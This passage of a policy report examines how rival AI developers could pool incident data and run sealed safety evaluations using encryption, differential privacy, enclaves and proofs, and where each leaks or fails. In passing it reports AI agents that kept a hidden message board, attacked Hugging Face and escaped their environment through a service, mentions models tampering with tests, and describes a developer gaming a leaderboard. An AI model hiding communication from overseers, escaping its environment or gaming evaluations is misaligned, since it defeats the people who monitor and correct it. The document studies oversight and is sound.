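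Errors are also hard to find when a sealed model reads the reports. METR's staff could check their AI agents' work against OpenAI's transcripts and question the people involved. If a sealed model overlooks a connection between two firms' reports, nobody could notice, because nobody has read both. Its findings would be most useful as leads. Two firms that learn of a probable match could decide to talk.

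### What encryption cannot check

All of these methods protect the data firms enter, but none checks that it is true. Volgushev and colleagues assume in their security model that even compromised participants submit valid data. If Firm A enters 2 instead of 12, its shares will look normal and the total will be 39. Active security would stop Firm A from tampering with the calculation afterwards, but not from entering a false number.

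Bluemke and colleagues treat input verification as a separate problem from input privacy. Digital signatures can prove that a record came from a particular source, and related techniques can show that it dates from a particular period. The system built by Duddu and He can also commit a firm to its exact input with a signed hash. An auditor with access to the firm's files could later check whether the input matched them. This would deter crude falsification, but it would again require letting an outsider see the raw data.

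Completeness is harder to establish, because a signed log contains only what was recorded. In early July 2026, OpenAI could have submitted an honest, signed and correctly encrypted report that omitted the agents' message board, because the people leading its response did not know the board existed.

The firms also have to count the same things. Suppose Firm C's 30 incidents include 20 near misses, while Firms A and B left theirs out. The protocol will still return 49. An analyst who could see all three lists would probably ask why Firm C had so many incidents and what it had counted. Under encryption, the other firms can't see Firm C's count, so all three have to agree on definitions and test them on sample cases before the first computation.

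## What the published result reveals when few firms take part

Input privacy protects each firm's data during the computation, but it doesn't limit what members can work out from the total they all receive at the end. That is called output privacy, and the usual security definition for multiparty computation does not require it. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, note that designers normally assume the data owners have agreed on a function that does not reveal too much, although there are few ways to check this. Whether PETs remove the drawbacks of revealing data therefore depends on the function and on the number of firms contributing, which might be six in a pool of frontier developers.

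### Recovering a firm's figure by subtraction

Suppose six developers had 90 incidents between them last year, an average of 15. As in the earlier sum with three firms, colluders can subtract their own figures from the total. If five of the six collude and had 62 incidents together, they can work out that the sixth had 28.

A change in membership can expose a firm without any collusion. If a seventh developer joins and the pool reissues last year's total as 104 instead of 90, every reader knows that the newcomer had 14 incidents. A firm that leaves is exposed too, since Baccarini and colleagues prove that a second computation with the same participants minus one reveals the missing participant's input completely. In their analysis, exposure is lowest when about half of the other participants change between the two runs, which six well-known competitors could hardly arrange. A pool can avoid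 the problem by never recomputing the total for an old period, because a new year's total also reflects changes in the other firms' figures.

A rival acting alone learns much less. Information theorists measure such leaks in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Identifying a count between 0 and 99 takes 6.6 bits if all values are equally likely. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) calculates how much a plain sum discloses about one such count. A single member of a six-firm pool can subtract its own figure, which leaves the sum of the other five counts and gives it an average of 0.163 bits about each. Three members acting together learn 0.316 bits about each of the others, four learn 0.721, and five learn the sixth firm's count exactly.

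Baccarini and colleagues therefore consider the disclosure low even with few participants. Their example is a study of pay gaps in Boston, whose designers recommended at least five contributors. With realistic salary data, six honest participants keep the average loss of uncertainty about any one salary below 5%, and 25 keep it to 1%. A pool of six developers with one curious member has only five honest participants, one too few to meet the 5% target.

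These averages are reassuring for a single annual total of ordinary incidents but misleading for totals near zero. If six firms report a total of zero cases of a model copying itself to an outside server, everyone knows that each firm reported zero. Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy, in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology* (2025), call this effect the binomial pathology. There are many ways to draw 50 balls from an urn of 100, but only one way to draw none and one way to draw all of them. In their example, 100 firms report what share of their computers has the latest security patch. An average of 50% reveals little about any one firm, but an average of 0% embarrasses all of them because it reveals that none has patched any computers.

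### Combining many totals

Pools rarely publish only one number. On SCRAM, an MIT platform, companies pool data about cyberattacks under encryption. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, lists the outputs of a SCRAM run with 25 firms, which total 161 values. These include total losses, losses attributed to each of 22 security measures, and the number of incidents in each of five bands of financial loss. Reynolds and colleagues write that organisations can now contribute without the risk of disclosing sensitive data to anyone.

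In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis that Reynolds and Scheffler helped to supervise, Magrefty reaches a different conclusion about the outputs. SCRAM ensures that nobody can read a firm's input or decrypt the results without the participants' authorisation, but it does not ensure that the results conceal the firms' identities, security or losses. Magrefty demonstrates this with a linear program, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value a quantity can take under a set of equations and inequalities. The variables are the firms' unknown entries, and the constraints are the published aggregates. If an entry's smallest and largest possible values are close together, an attacker effectively knows the entry.

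In a small invented example, a pool reports three incidents that cost $6.3 million in total. Two fall in the band from $50,000 to $500,000 and one in the band above $5 million. The two smaller incidents together cost between $0.1 million and $1 million, so the large one cost between $5.3 million and $6.2 million. A member that suffered one of the smaller incidents, at a cost of $400,000, can narrow this to between $5.4 million and $5.85 million. If the press has reported a serious breach at another member, it can also link the figure to that firm. A computer can solve the same kind of problem for 161 values at once.

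Developers would want breakdowns of this sort, but every breakdown by cause, severity or type of model adds constraints that an attacker can use.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack of this kind can achieve, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It applies to a randomised procedure M, such as adding up a dataset and then adding random noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

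Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here exp(ε) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power ε. With ε = 1, any result is at most 2.72 times as likely with a given record as without it, so the result gives only weak evidence about the record. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1. With ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which hardly limits what the result can reveal about the record.

The amount of noise depends on ε and on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one record could change the true answer. Sensitivity has to cover every dataset that might occur. Calculating it from the actual data would itself reveal something about them. The Laplace mechanism draws its noise x from the distribution with density

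exp(−|x|/b) / (2b), where b = Δ/ε.

Adding or removing one record changes the true answer by at most Δ, so the probability density of any published value changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b). This factor equals exp(ε), the limit in the definition of differential privacy. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b.

Anyone who knows the noise added to a published result can subtract it. In a conventional statistical office, a trusted curator generates the noise. Competing firms without a curator can generate it jointly inside the multiparty computation, so that no firm sees it.

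### Protecting a firm or protecting an incident

The definition does not specify what counts as a record. If a record is everything that one firm submits, the noise has to hide the difference between a firm with no incidents and a firm with the maximum allowed. Suppose the pool caps each firm's count at 50 and sets ε = 1. Then Δ is 50 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 71, however many firms take part. If firms average 15 incidents, the consequences are as follows:

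| Number of firms | True total | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90 | 71 | 79% |
| 25 | 375 | 71 | 19% |
| 500 | 7,500 | 71 | 0.9% |

For six firms, the published figure would fall between −60 and 240 in 95% of cases, and it would be negative about one time in twelve. Readers could not tell from it whether incidents had doubled since the previous year. Publishing percentages would not help. *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (2024) gives the sensitivity of a proportion as 1/n, where n is the number of records. The share of six firms that had suffered a particular attack would therefore carry noise of about 24 percentage points at ε = 1.

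A weaker privacy setting, meaning a higher ε, makes the statistics more accurate but exposes the firms again. Clark and colleagues compare their 100 firms with a pool of 10, where each firm has ten times as much influence on the average. Raising ε from 1 to 10 restores the original accuracy, but an attacker who knows nine of the answers can then guess the tenth very accurately. In the six-firm pool, ε = 10 reduces the noise to about 7 incidents. Five colluding firms could then estimate the sixth firm's count to within 15 in 95% of cases, which is enough to tell a firm with 5 incidents from one with 45.

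The cap also distorts the result, because a firm with 120 incidents would report only 50, making the total too low in a year when something had gone badly wrong. Raising the cap to 120 would more than double the noise. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (2023) describes the same dilemma in US business statistics, where a single hospital or large retailer may account for most of the jobs in a rural area. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data* (2025) proposes protection that varies with a firm's size, preferably on a square-root scale. If the protection is set to hide differences of one unit on that scale, outsiders cannot readily tell a firm with 100 incidents from one with 81 or 121, or a firm with 4 from one with 1 or 9. This takes less noise than hiding the whole range from 0 to 50, but rivals could still tell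 a good record from a bad one.

If a record is a single incident, Δ is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4, so a total of 90 would usually appear as a number between 87 and 93. This hides whether a particular incident is in the data, which might be valuable to a firm that has kept one secret, but five colluding firms could still calculate the sixth firm's total to within about three. The guarantee weakens as more records change together. For a firm with 15 incidents, ε is effectively 15, and the factor in the definition rises from 2.72 to more than three million. The guarantee weakens further if one event produces several records, as when a firm logs each agent that escapes in the same test as a separate incident.

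A pool's operator could truthfully advertise "differential privacy with ε = 1" under either definition. *DPolicy* (2025) warns that narrow units of protection allow attractive values of ε and can create a false sense of privacy. Competing firms usually care most about concealing their totals, so incident-level protection addresses only a small part of their concern.

The favourable results for differential privacy come from much larger datasets. *Access Denied* (2025) tested it for auditors who check algorithms for errors. The statistics remained reliable at ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000 people in the data, but needed an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000. The unit of protection was the person, and the auditors didn't need to know anything about any individual. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) argues that anonymisation can work only if the insight an analyst wants is much larger than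 the unit of protection, but in a pool of six developers, one firm is a sixth of the industry.

These calculations assume the worst case, an attacker who knows every record except one. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) argues that this assumption exaggerates the loss of privacy in practice, because an attacker's uncertainty about the other records also acts as noise. It calculates that this uncertainty still helps with only 100 records. Similarly, Clark and colleagues write that an attacker who lacks two of the firms' 100 answers learns essentially nothing from the noisy average. But a pool of six competitors is much closer to that worst case, because each firm knows its own figure and may learn others from public reports or rivals' former employees. *Statistical Privacy* also finds that the benefit of this uncertainty largely disappears when a property is very rare or almost universal, so it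 would not help with severe incidents.

### Repeated releases

Each release discloses a little more, and under differential privacy the amounts add up. Two releases with ε = 1 give a combined guarantee of ε = 2. If a pool published a total every quarter at ε = 1, the factor for the year would be exp(4), or about 55. Disclosure accumulates because repeated releases can be combined. If the pool answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the answers would reduce noise of 71 to about 7.

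Members therefore have to set a privacy budget, a maximum for the sum of the epsilons, and divide it among their questions. With a budget of 1 for the year, each quarterly total gets an epsilon of 0.25. If the cap stays at 50, the noise rises to 283, against an expected quarterly total of about 23. A lower quarterly cap would reduce the noise but would undercount any firm whose incidents came in a burst, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026.

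Detailed statistics use up the budget even faster. SCRAM's outputs include counts of how many firms have implemented each of the 22 security measures to each of four degrees. Even if the platform released nothing else, a total ε of 1 would leave only 1/22 for each measure. The noise on each count would then have a standard deviation of 31, which is more than the total number of firms, 25.

A pool can start a new privacy budget each January, but this protects a firm's figure for a single year and not its pattern over several. If a developer has far more incidents than its peers every year, the published results will gradually reveal that. The pool also needs to carry its budget over when membership or management changes, because a new committee cannot withdraw answers already given.

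Noise also helps little when two developers match their lists of banned accounts or exploited flaws. Adding false matches would send engineers after legitimate accounts, and dropping real ones would hide shared attackers. With only two parties, each also knows whose list matched its own. Differential privacy therefore suits counts rather than matches, and with six firms it works poorly even for counts.

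### Methods for small groups

Magrefty's thesis also sets out new privacy guarantees for SCRAM that draw on differential privacy and on predicate singling out, in which an attacker tries to find a description that fits exactly one record. Magrefty found that existing privacy methods are inadequate for small datasets and proposed two substitutes.

Integer-binary randomised response turns a whole number into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a firm had more than ten incidents, and each firm then randomises its answers. Social scientists developed the classic version of randomised response for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If it lands on heads, a second coin flip decides whether they say yes or no. A yes does not prove that the true answer is yes, because respondents whose true answer is no still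 say yes a quarter of the time. To estimate the share of respondents whose true answer is yes, the analyst doubles the share who said yes and subtracts one half.

Clustering-based output perturbation groups similar values in the results and reports summary statistics for each group. This blurs individual figures but preserves the overall distribution and the relative sizes.

Magrefty concludes that the two techniques balance privacy and usefulness and show that private computation on small datasets is feasible, but the thesis's abstract gives no error rates. A rough calculation suggests that this balance is hard to achieve with six firms. If three of them had more than ten incidents, the classic coin procedure, which corresponds to ε = 1.1, would estimate the number of such firms with a standard deviation of 2.1, so an estimate of one or five would not be unusual. At the same ε, Laplace noise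 added inside the encrypted computation would have a standard deviation of 1.3 firms, which is better but still large for a group of six. The coin procedure has the advantage that each firm controls its own protection.

Clustering also has problems with so few firms. Suppose the six counts are 2, 3, 4, 20, 22 and 39. If the pool paired 20 with 22 and reported their exact average of 21, each of those firms could calculate the other's count. Two groups of three would have averages of 3 and 27. These averages would usefully show that half the developers have many more incidents than the rest, but would hide the firm with 39. Any two firms in the upper group could also together work out the third's count, unless the pool added noise to the averages.

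In an earlier MIT thesis, *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence (2022) ran into the same limits when studying the counts that SCRAM publishes. Because there were few contributors and users could tolerate little noise, Pence looked for an alternative to differential privacy and developed a mechanism called deniable privacy, which Pence considers the right compromise for SCRAM. In 2025, Clark and colleagues were still advising analysts of firm-level data to choose the noise based on the actual harm a release could do, and only then to calculate ε. This advice is sensible, but it replaces a mathematical guarantee with a judgement that competing firms would have to agree on.

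### Coarser figures, longer periods and larger pools

A pool could publish less detail instead of adding noise. If it reports only that the total lies between 51 and 100, five colluding firms with 62 incidents learn that the sixth had at most 38. If the five had 97, however, they learn that it had at most 3, so the protection depends on where the total falls. Incidents could also almost double, from 51 to 100, without changing the published band. Clark and colleagues prefer to count firms, for instance those that have patched more than half of their computers. A firm in the lower group can then claim to have patched 49%. They caution that with ten firms, noise makes the counts less useful if there are more than a very few groups. In *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, the same researchers also consider the median, which doesn't show how bad the worst firms are. Publishing the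 median does little to reduce the noise needed for formal differential privacy, since in a pool of seven firms one firm can, in the worst case, move the median by the whole range up to the cap.

Minimum group sizes are a common safeguard, and antitrust advisers recommend them for separate reasons. A pool might publish a category only if at least five firms reported incidents in it. With six members, this would suppress most of the informative categories and all of the rare ones. Suppression can also fail, because if the pool publishes the overall total and all categories but one, anyone can calculate the missing category. If the pool prints zeros, readers can also infer from a blank cell that between one and four firms had such incidents. The minimum also needs to account for collusion. If three of six firms belong to the same alliance and share their figures, the six offer only as much protection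 as four.

Asking fewer questions leaves more of the privacy budget for each and gives a linear program fewer answers to work from. But the error in the six-firm total is 79% even when the whole budget goes to one question. Members would also have to choose their questions before they knew what had gone wrong, and in June 2026 hardly anyone would have thought to ask about message boards in package managers.

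Pooling over three years instead of one would leave the error at 79%. Six firms would accumulate 270 incidents, but each firm could then contribute up to 150, so the noise would triple along with the total. The pool would, however, use its privacy budget only once, whereas three annual totals sharing that budget would each have noise of 212 on a total of 90. If bad years tend to even out, a three-year cap below 150 would bring a further improvement. The delay is a serious drawback, since two months passed between the first message that OpenAI's agents left for one another and their attack on Hugging Face.

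Adding firms is the most effective way to reduce the error in counts. At 15 incidents per firm, about 95 firms would bring the error down to 5%. The Open Secure AI Alliance, with more than 120 member organisations, would be big enough. Frontier developers could invite smaller developers and companies that deploy their models, but most of these would have fewer incidents, and of different kinds. If 494 such companies joined the six frontier developers and averaged one incident each, the total would be 584 and the noise would be 12% of that. Only 15% of the incidents would come from the frontier developers, so a 50% rise in their incidents would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

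Adding members does not help the pool detect rare, severe events. Suppose developers want an alarm that sounds if any member has had a model copy itself to an outside server. Let p be the probability of an alarm when one firm has had such an incident, and q the probability when none has. With ε = 1, p can be at most 2.72 × q, and the probability of silence without an incident, 1 − q, can be at most 2.72 × (1 − p). Under these limits, the best alarm with equal error rates has p = 73% and q = 27%, so it would miss 27% of incidents and give a false alarm in 27% of the periods without one. The limits apply to every mechanism with ε = 1, whether the pool has six members or 500, and whether it protects firms or single incidents.

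An exact alarm would be reliable and would disclose only one bit, but in a pool of six, each unaffected member would learn from it that the incident had happened at one or more of five known companies. Developers might well accept that for an event serious enough to make all of them check their own systems. But they would be relying on their rivals' discretion, and the affected firm could expect questions the same day.

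## Testing a rival's model without handing over the model or the test

A joint safety evaluation needs only two firms, and both expect to learn about one particular model, so there is no need to hide a firm within a small group. But one firm still has to protect its model, and the other its test.

The developer will not release its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone with a copy of them has the model. The tester will not release its questions, partly because some are hazardous. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain details a weapon-maker would want. Any question also stops being useful if the developer trains on it, even by accident, because the score then rises without the model becoming safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence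 of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined.

Testers usually reach a model through its API, the interface that customers' software uses, so the developer can see every question. Google DeepMind's announcement of a technical alternative, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says that contracts and promises not to log the questions have long kept them confidential. Giving the tester the model's weights would protect the questions, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unprotected weights for this purpose. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' independence is harder to trust when they lack privacy. If the tester is a competitor, its questions may also reveal which failures it has found in its own models.

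### A trial with stand-ins

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source privacy software, tried to protect both secrets with a secure enclave. Staff from Anthropic played the developer, and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, supplied the test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

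1. Each side put its asset on its own server, together with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions, and submitted it with rules for what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run.
3. Anthropic and the institute each read the code and approved it without seeing the other's asset.
4. The enclave, on a Microsoft cloud server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, produced certificates that let both sides check which software it was running.
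5. Both sides sent their assets through encrypted channels. The code ran, the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down and erased everything else.

With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the assets, computing and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

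The times are short partly because the task was tiny. The test used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. Both were already public, so nobody would have lost anything if the enclave had leaked. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally hide.

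Beers and Toner write that larger models will need significant engineering but that the foundational research problems are solved, which was optimistic. The security firm Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp service built on the same AMD and Nvidia enclave technology and found 28 issues, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The trial is better evidence that two organisations can agree on a computation without seeing each other's data than that the foundational problems are solved.

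### A proprietary model in an enclave

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that the test had been repeated, this time with model weights and prompts that were actually secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with private prompts about content harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

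Some of the code in this trial was also secret. A developer may not want to show how it runs its model, but a tester cannot safely approve hidden code that might copy its questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program, provided that software in the enclave checks that those parts call only functions from an agreed list, such as basic arithmetic on arrays of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. This was too much work for Gemini, which relied on proprietary functions that the team could not replace within the project. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code, a limitation that AVERI knew about and accepted.

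AVERI also had to trust Google's cloud, which hosted the server, and Google's services, which signed and verified the attestation report. The 2025 attacks on server memory worked without the chip manufacturer's help, although Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider could cheat only by colluding with the manufacturer. Even so, AVERI was better off than it would have been with an API, because Google would have had to attack its own server to read the prompts instead of just logging them.

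Flash Lite is a light, older model that ran on a single graphics processor, although Google DeepMind calls it "frontier class". The largest models need many processors working together, and Trask and colleagues leave that setup to future work. They report no scores. They consider legal agreements and code review, rather than computing speed, the main bottleneck. Neither trial involved two competing developers, who would probably negotiate harder over the agreements and the code review.

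### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models without any PET. In the summer of 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on August 27. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

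OpenAI's tests produced a mixed picture:

- The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, slightly ahead of o3.
- They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- On factual questions they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The two OpenAI models refused less but made more false statements.
- In tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own aims, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

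Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It judged o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI cautioned against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models better. In one of its tests, OpenAI took prompts that people had found by attacking particular models and replayed them on the others. A model could do well on that test and still have weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

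The exercise does not appear to have been repeated in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September that the companies had come close to doing so. According to a Chinese summary of the report, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would test only the other's released models, through an API, and promise not to keep the other's data. The deal was then "abandoned for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in Ehsan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

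Ehsan suggests two reasons, both largely conjecture. One is distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The other is liability, because if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, there is a record that it knew about the risk.

An enclave could have helped prevent distillation. If it released only scores, the tester would have no answers to train on and would be technically unable to keep the data it had promised not to keep. The enclave could also have hidden each company's questions from the other. It would not have made the weights any safer, since an API does not expose them anyway, and it would have done little to reduce liability, since a company that gets a bad score has been warned of a problem however the score was computed.

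### What a sealed test leaves out

Releasing only scores makes mistakes in the test hard to find. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3, but the models were about equal once the researchers allowed for the automatic grader's errors. Someone has to read the models' answers to notice such errors. AVERI's staff could read them because the enclave released the outputs, but a competitor with the same access could again use the answers for distillation.

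A developer that learns only that its model failed 4% of a hidden test does not know what to repair. The tester can share some of the failed questions, but those questions are then no longer secret.

A fixed program is also poorly suited to exploratory testing. A researcher who sees something odd will want to change the prompt, try again and perhaps look at how the model was trained. Few researchers would make much progress if every change needed another half-hour of joint approval. The parties could instead approve a program that lets the tester converse freely with the model, but then the developer could not see what a competitor was extracting from it.

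Tests of agents are harder still, because the agents need tools, other computers and sometimes a network. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own test environment, since the hash of the software would no longer match. This would work only if the system kept measuring the software as it ran, because an agent can exploit a flaw in a running program without changing the file that the processor hashed at loading. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that was meant to be part of their environment.

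An enclave also can't make a company willing to submit an unreleased model. It hides the weights, but a competitor would still learn from the results what the company's next product can do, and antitrust law raises further doubts. Both the 2025 exercise and the abandoned deal were limited to released models, although finding a dangerous ability is most useful before release.

### Proving a score

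A developer can also run the test itself and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it reported the result honestly. This kind of proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it.

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code does not reveal the weights, but the developer cannot later pass off different weights as the ones behind it.
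2. The tester sends the questions.
3. The developer runs the model and computes a proof that the committed weights produced these answers to these questions. The proof can also cover the grading.
4. The tester checks the proof against the commitment, without access to the weights.

The developer commits to a model before it sees the questions, so it cannot train that model on them. But it sees them in step 2 and could use them for its next model, so the tester needs new questions each time. The method is also unsuitable for hazardous questions, because the developer sees them.

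Such proofs take far more computing than the test itself. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 1,000 questions would take about ten days on one machine. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours per question. Newer methods have probably reduced these times, but an enclave needs far less computing and can certify much the same thing, if the parties trust the hardware.

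Neither method shows that the tested model is the one customers use. Beers and Toner say future systems could include protection against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one. To show this with proofs, the developer would also have to supply them for answers given to customers, at least in spot checks.

### Combining only the scores

Developers could avoid most of this machinery by running a common test on their own models and pooling only the scores. Each would keep its model and the model's answers private. AILuminate would be a natural candidate for the test, since MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists people from Amazon and Anthropic who have worked in the group responsible for it.

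Two firms could compute only which of them scored better, since each could work out the other's score from an average. A larger group would face the same trade-off between detail and exposure as with incident counts. Every participant would also have the questions, so the test would have to be one that developers can safely see.

Honesty is a bigger problem, because a firm can choose favourable settings, or test several versions and submit the best. Trask and colleagues cite research by Singh and colleagues on a frontier developer that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. A proof would confirm the winning model's score but would not disclose the other 26 attempts. To prevent this, the firms would need to commit in advance to one model and one run.

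### Evaluators inside the company

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit outside evaluators under contract. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

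Human assessors can investigate things that nobody could program a test to check in advance. They can question staff, follow up a surprising transcript and find out whether the company had switched its monitors on. They can also judge a company's testing methods. While preparing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. It then spent several weeks sharing its results and methods with outside assessors, who recommended improvements, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

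The weak point is the evaluators' independence. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science. Access alone does not guarantee useful findings, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

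| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Can the tester follow up a surprise? | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Tester and developer | Yes, by asking more questions | The developer's promise not to use the questions |
| Enclave | Tester | Only within the approved program | The hardware and whoever hosts it |
| Proof of a score | Tester and developer | No | That the tested model is the one in use |
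| Pooled scores | Every participant | No | Each firm's own report |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators, and usually the developer | Yes, including in internal records | The evaluators' independence and the redactions |

Cryptography has the clearest advantage when the tester is forbidden to show its questions to the developer, even under contract. A government institute with classified knowledge of biological weapons is one such tester. Placing the institute's staff at the developer would not solve this if the questions still had to run on the developer's ordinary servers.

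It also helps when many organisations want to run fixed tests repeatedly. A developer can vet six people from METR, but it is unlikely to give employee-like access to every national institute, let alone to a competitor. Once both sides have approved a program, they can reuse it for each new model. Either side can still refuse to start a run, but they can agree beforehand who will receive the result, which leaves less room to argue about publication after a bad score.

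Embedded evaluators are a much better choice than sealed tests for an investigation like the one at OpenAI in August 2026. They could also make sealed tests more credible by using their access to the company's systems to check that the weights in the enclave match those of the model that customers or staff use.

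## When rival firms have pooled data under encryption

As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet offered frontier developers a working encrypted pool for their incident data, so their preference for contracts and visiting evaluators is weak evidence of how they would respond to one. Companies in other industries have had such offers since 2008. Sugar-beet growers, employers, technology firms and drug makers have all contributed confidential figures to joint computations, and most cases left some record of who joined, what they gained and whether they took part again.

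The closest precedent is SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), the MIT platform on which organisations combine records of cyberattacks and losses. Magrefty showed that SCRAM's published totals can expose individual members.

### SCRAM's first computation

SCRAM was built to address concerns that an AI developer's lawyers would recognize. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* describes companies that fear reporting attacks will hurt their public image, and that leave out details because competitors might learn how they protect themselves. Companies could already pool such data through a trusted third party, but Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that they often refused because someone could break into the third party or its staff could release the data by accident. SCRAM's designers thus started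 from the first two premises of the case for encrypted pooling, that firms stay silent because disclosure would harm them and that encryption prevents that harm.

SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption with a jointly held key. Each firm encrypts a spreadsheet of answers, a central server adds up the matching cells, and every firm must then use its key to unlock the totals.

The designers published the first results in *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020). The computation covered six large firms, 171 security measures recommended by the Center for Internet Security and 49 incidents, according to Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020). MIT's announcement gives figures of seven firms and 50 incidents, but Reynolds and colleagues, two of whom worked on the first study, also report six firms.

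These companies averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. The researchers wanted firms that could spare people to help design the questions and collect the answers internally. Each firm listed its losses from attacks over two years and identified the security measures whose failure had led to them. Someone had to do this work by hand for every incident, and encryption did not reduce it.

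Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million in total: failures to stop malware, attacks through network ports that should have been closed, and poor use of logs of activity on company systems. The result for network ports was the most surprising, because every firm had reported that it blocked unauthorised ports. It gave security chiefs a reason to check their blocks again. But the totals did not show why the blocks had failed, or whether some firms had overstated how well they blocked ports. A pooled count of sandbox escapes would have the same limits.

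The researchers told Help Net Security that many of the firms they had approached were interested but "wanted to see the results of the first computation before contributing their own data". These firms held back even though SCRAM had removed the need to trust anyone with readable records. The most likely reason is that they did not yet know whether the results would be worth the effort, which is the third premise. Some may also have been declining politely, or waiting to see whether the encryption protected other firms' data. The pool cannot produce any results if every firm waits to see the first ones before contributing.

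The team hoped to expand into electricity, finance and biotechnology. Reynolds said that with 70 or 80 companies they could put a dollar figure on the risk of particular defences failing. The researchers acknowledged in 2020 that the results might reveal the size of a single loss, and a larger group would make that harder to work out.

### Eighty towns and twenty-five firms

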